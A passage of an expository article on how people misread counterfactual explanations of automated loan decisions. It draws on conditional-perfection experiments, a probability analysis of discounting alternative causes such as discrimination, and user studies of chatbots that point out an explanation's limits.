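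The averages are also limited because they count only successful plans, so a participant who tried a fast plan and failed added nothing to the semester figures. Anyone with no successful plan under one of the two explanations dropped out of that comparison. For the misaligned timetable, this left 82 of the 100 participants in the first experiment and 79 of the 102 in the third. Upadhyay and colleagues also point out that their participants weren't facing rejection themselves, and that the data and the formula were artificial. Still, the experiments show that a true counterfactual can lead people to choose a slower route than a less precise explanation would.

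### From "if" to "only if"

If some of the counsellors did believe that the counterfactual gave the only route, they took "if" to mean "only if". Linguists have studied this inference, conditional perfection, since the 1970s. On a common account, an applicant who hears "if your income were higher, you would be accepted" reasons as follows:

1. She wants to know what would get her accepted.
2. If the speaker knew that something else would work, such as larger savings, he would have mentioned it.
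3. He didn't mention it, so he doesn't know that larger savings would work.
4. He does know whether they would work.
5. Therefore, they wouldn't.

Without the fourth step, she can conclude only that the speaker doesn't know of another way. The second step also depends on the question, because a speaker asked only about income has no reason to mention savings.

In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, Evcen, Bale and Barner tested both steps with videos. A woman called Mary presses a red, a blue and an orange button, each of which plays an animal sound that only she can hear through headphones. Someone asks her a question, and she replies that if you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking. Participants then say whether the orange button also plays a dog barking, answering "Yes", "No" or "Can't tell". The logically correct answer is "Can't tell", and the instructions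 mention that several buttons may play the same sound.

In the first experiment, with 98 people, the answers depended strongly on the question Mary had heard. Excluding the few "Yes" answers, 65% of answers were "No" after "Which of these buttons will play a dog sound?", compared with 22% after "What will happen if I press the blue button?" and 29% after a general question about the buttons. In a follow-up, "What buttons will play a dog sound?" produced at least as many "No" answers, so the result probably wasn't due to the word "which" suggesting that there was only one such button.

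A rejected applicant who asks what would get her accepted is like the person who asks which button barks. Her question invites an exhaustive reading, in which the answer lists everything that would work. Someone who asks a bank only whether a higher income would help is less likely to take "yes, if it were above £45,000" as ruling out other ways to get accepted.

In the second experiment, 55 people watched Mary test two squares and two triangles in different colours. Someone asked which shape would bark. When Mary mentioned only the blue square, 84% of the answers were that the red square would not bark, even though the question wasn't about colour. Listeners draw conclusions even from details nobody asked for, as with the pigeon and the scarlet patch.

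The third experiment, with 72 people, varied what Mary knew. When she had tried all three buttons, 72% of the answers about the button she didn't mention were "No", compared with only 21% when she hadn't tried that button. Most participants therefore didn't treat "if" as "only if" when they could see that the speaker couldn't know.

Seven earlier experiments by Cariani and Rips found no effect of the question, as Evcen and colleagues report. In one, Mary says that if John understood Chapter 5, he did well on a test. People can easily think of other ways to do well, such as cheating or lucky guesses, even when someone has asked for all of them. A loan decision may be more like the test than the three buttons, since most applicants can think of several things a bank might care about. The 65% and 72% therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of how many applicants would misread a letter.

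### Putting a program in Mary's place

A tool that stops at the first counterfactual it finds is like Mary when she has tried only some of the buttons, because it has no information about the changes it didn't check. But applicants may assume that the computer that made the decision must know everything that would have changed it. They would then wrongly trust the fourth step of the inference.

Evcen and colleagues used only a human speaker, so their results don't show whether people make this assumption about software. There is some indirect support for the idea that they do. Miller reports the psychologist Denis Hilton's argument that explanations are conversations and should follow Grice's rules for cooperative speakers, including the rule to give enough information. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) notes growing evidence that users talk to AI systems, and perhaps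 treat them, as if they were human. But someone can speak politely to a chatbot without believing that it has checked every alternative.

People also draw inferences from the choice of causal words. In *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, Beller and Gerstenberg (2025) tested how people use and understand "caused", "enabled", "affected" and "made no difference". They found that these expressions differ in specificity, and that listeners use this difference to work out what happened. For instance, people who hear that a gunsmith "caused the sheriff to die" tend to think of something less direct than killing, because the speaker could have said "killed". If a bank's template printed "affected" for every feature, an applicant might similarly infer that her income did not cause the refusal, although the program could not have printed any other word.

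A direct test would repeat the button experiment with a program answering instead of a person. Half the participants would learn that the program had checked every button, and half that it had stopped at the first one that barked. If both groups answered "No" equally often, the second group would be drawing a conclusion that the program's search didn't support. If the second group answered "Can't tell" much more often than the first, a sentence in the refusal letter about how the program searched might prevent many mistakes.

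### When one cause is a reason to doubt another

An applicant may also doubt an unnamed cause because the named one already accounts for the refusal. Psychologists call this discounting, and it can be rational, but only to a limited extent.

Suppose an applicant with a short contract thinks there is a 50% chance that a bank refuses everyone with a short contract and, independently, a 20% chance that it refuses everyone in her ethnic group. Suppose nothing else could lead the bank to refuse her. Her chance of being refused is then the chance that at least one of the rules exists, which is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 60%. If the bank refuses her, she should raise her estimate of discrimination from 20% to 0.2/0.6, or about 33%.

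She then learns from a reliable outsider that the bank does refuse everyone with a short contract. Her estimate should fall back to 20%, because she would have been refused anyway and the refusal is no longer evidence of discrimination. It shouldn't fall any further, because the rule about contracts isn't evidence that the bank treats her group fairly.

It is different if she learns about the contract from the bank's own letter, because the bank chose what to include. What she should believe then depends on what the bank writes when both rules apply:

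| The bank's letter when both rules apply | Chance of discrimination if the letter names only the contract |
| --- | --- |
| Names both reasons | 0% |
| Names one at random | 11% |
| Names only the contract | 20% |

The exhaustive reading is correct for the first bank. If the letter comes from the third bank, its not mentioning ethnicity is no evidence that ethnicity played no part. A bank that hides discrimination or searches for a convenient explanation follows the same policy. An applicant who doesn't know the bank's policy can't tell how much less she should suspect discrimination after reading the letter.

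Discounting should also be weaker if the two causes tend to occur together. Suppose she thinks a bank with one crude rule is more likely to have the other, so the chance of both is 15% instead of 10%. Her estimate should then fall only from about 36% to 30% when she learns of the contract rule from the outsider.

If the cause named in an explanation wouldn't have been enough by itself, it is no reason to dismiss other possible causes. An applicant who is told she was refused because of her short contract, but knows that the bank approves most people with short contracts, should suspect that something else contributed.

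### Looking in only one direction

In conditional perfection and discounting, people draw a conclusion about a cause they have thought of, whereas a contrastive question may keep them from discovering the cause at all.

Someone who asks why Alex rather than somebody else ate the cake will look for differences between people, while someone who asks why Alex ate the cake rather than another food will look for differences between foods. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020) studied 340 adults who had to discover imperfect patterns that predicted an outcome. The best predictions required more than one kind of pattern. Participants who committed to one contrast were worse at discovering alternative patterns.

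An applicant could therefore understand that a contrastive answer doesn't rule out other causes and still miss one. If she keeps comparing herself with her neighbour Ben, who also applied on paper, she has no reason to consider the paper form as a cause. The study wasn't about explanations of classifiers, so applying it to applicants or auditors is an extrapolation, but it suggests that an auditor should change the comparison case from time to time.

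### Asking users what an explanation leaves out

The clearest evidence would come from showing people one counterfactual and asking whether any feature it doesn't mention could also have changed the decision. Two studies from 2026 come close to doing this, but neither reports an answer to that question.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) is about statements that a change would have made no difference, such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful". Participants compared these with versions that added a supporting feature, here "as you have a fair credit score", and found the longer version more useful 69% of the time. So people appreciate hearing about the added feature, but the comparison doesn't show what they would have believed about it after reading only the short version.

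In the other study, by Xuan and colleagues, most of the nine interviewees took the features in a counterfactual to be the most important ones. They later saw all three kinds of explanation side by side and then put questions to a chatbot that supplied further explanations, but neither reliably corrected their mistakes. One interviewee read an explanation that did rank the features by importance and still believed the counterfactual had ranked them too.

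Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells users why the explanation they're viewing can't answer their question and then shows them one that can. Their test with 316 people used feature attributions and curves that show how the score changes as one feature varies, but no counterfactuals.

Participants saw explanations for two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants without its help. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer when it was right:

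| Help during practice | Attributions | Curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short note on what the explanation shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that points out the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People with the full chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer. For attributions, their accuracy on those questions was 80.4%, compared with 67.6% for people who had only the note. They had apparently learned to distinguish the two kinds of question, rather than simply to choose "cannot tell" more often. But they still gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of the questions that the explanation couldn't answer.
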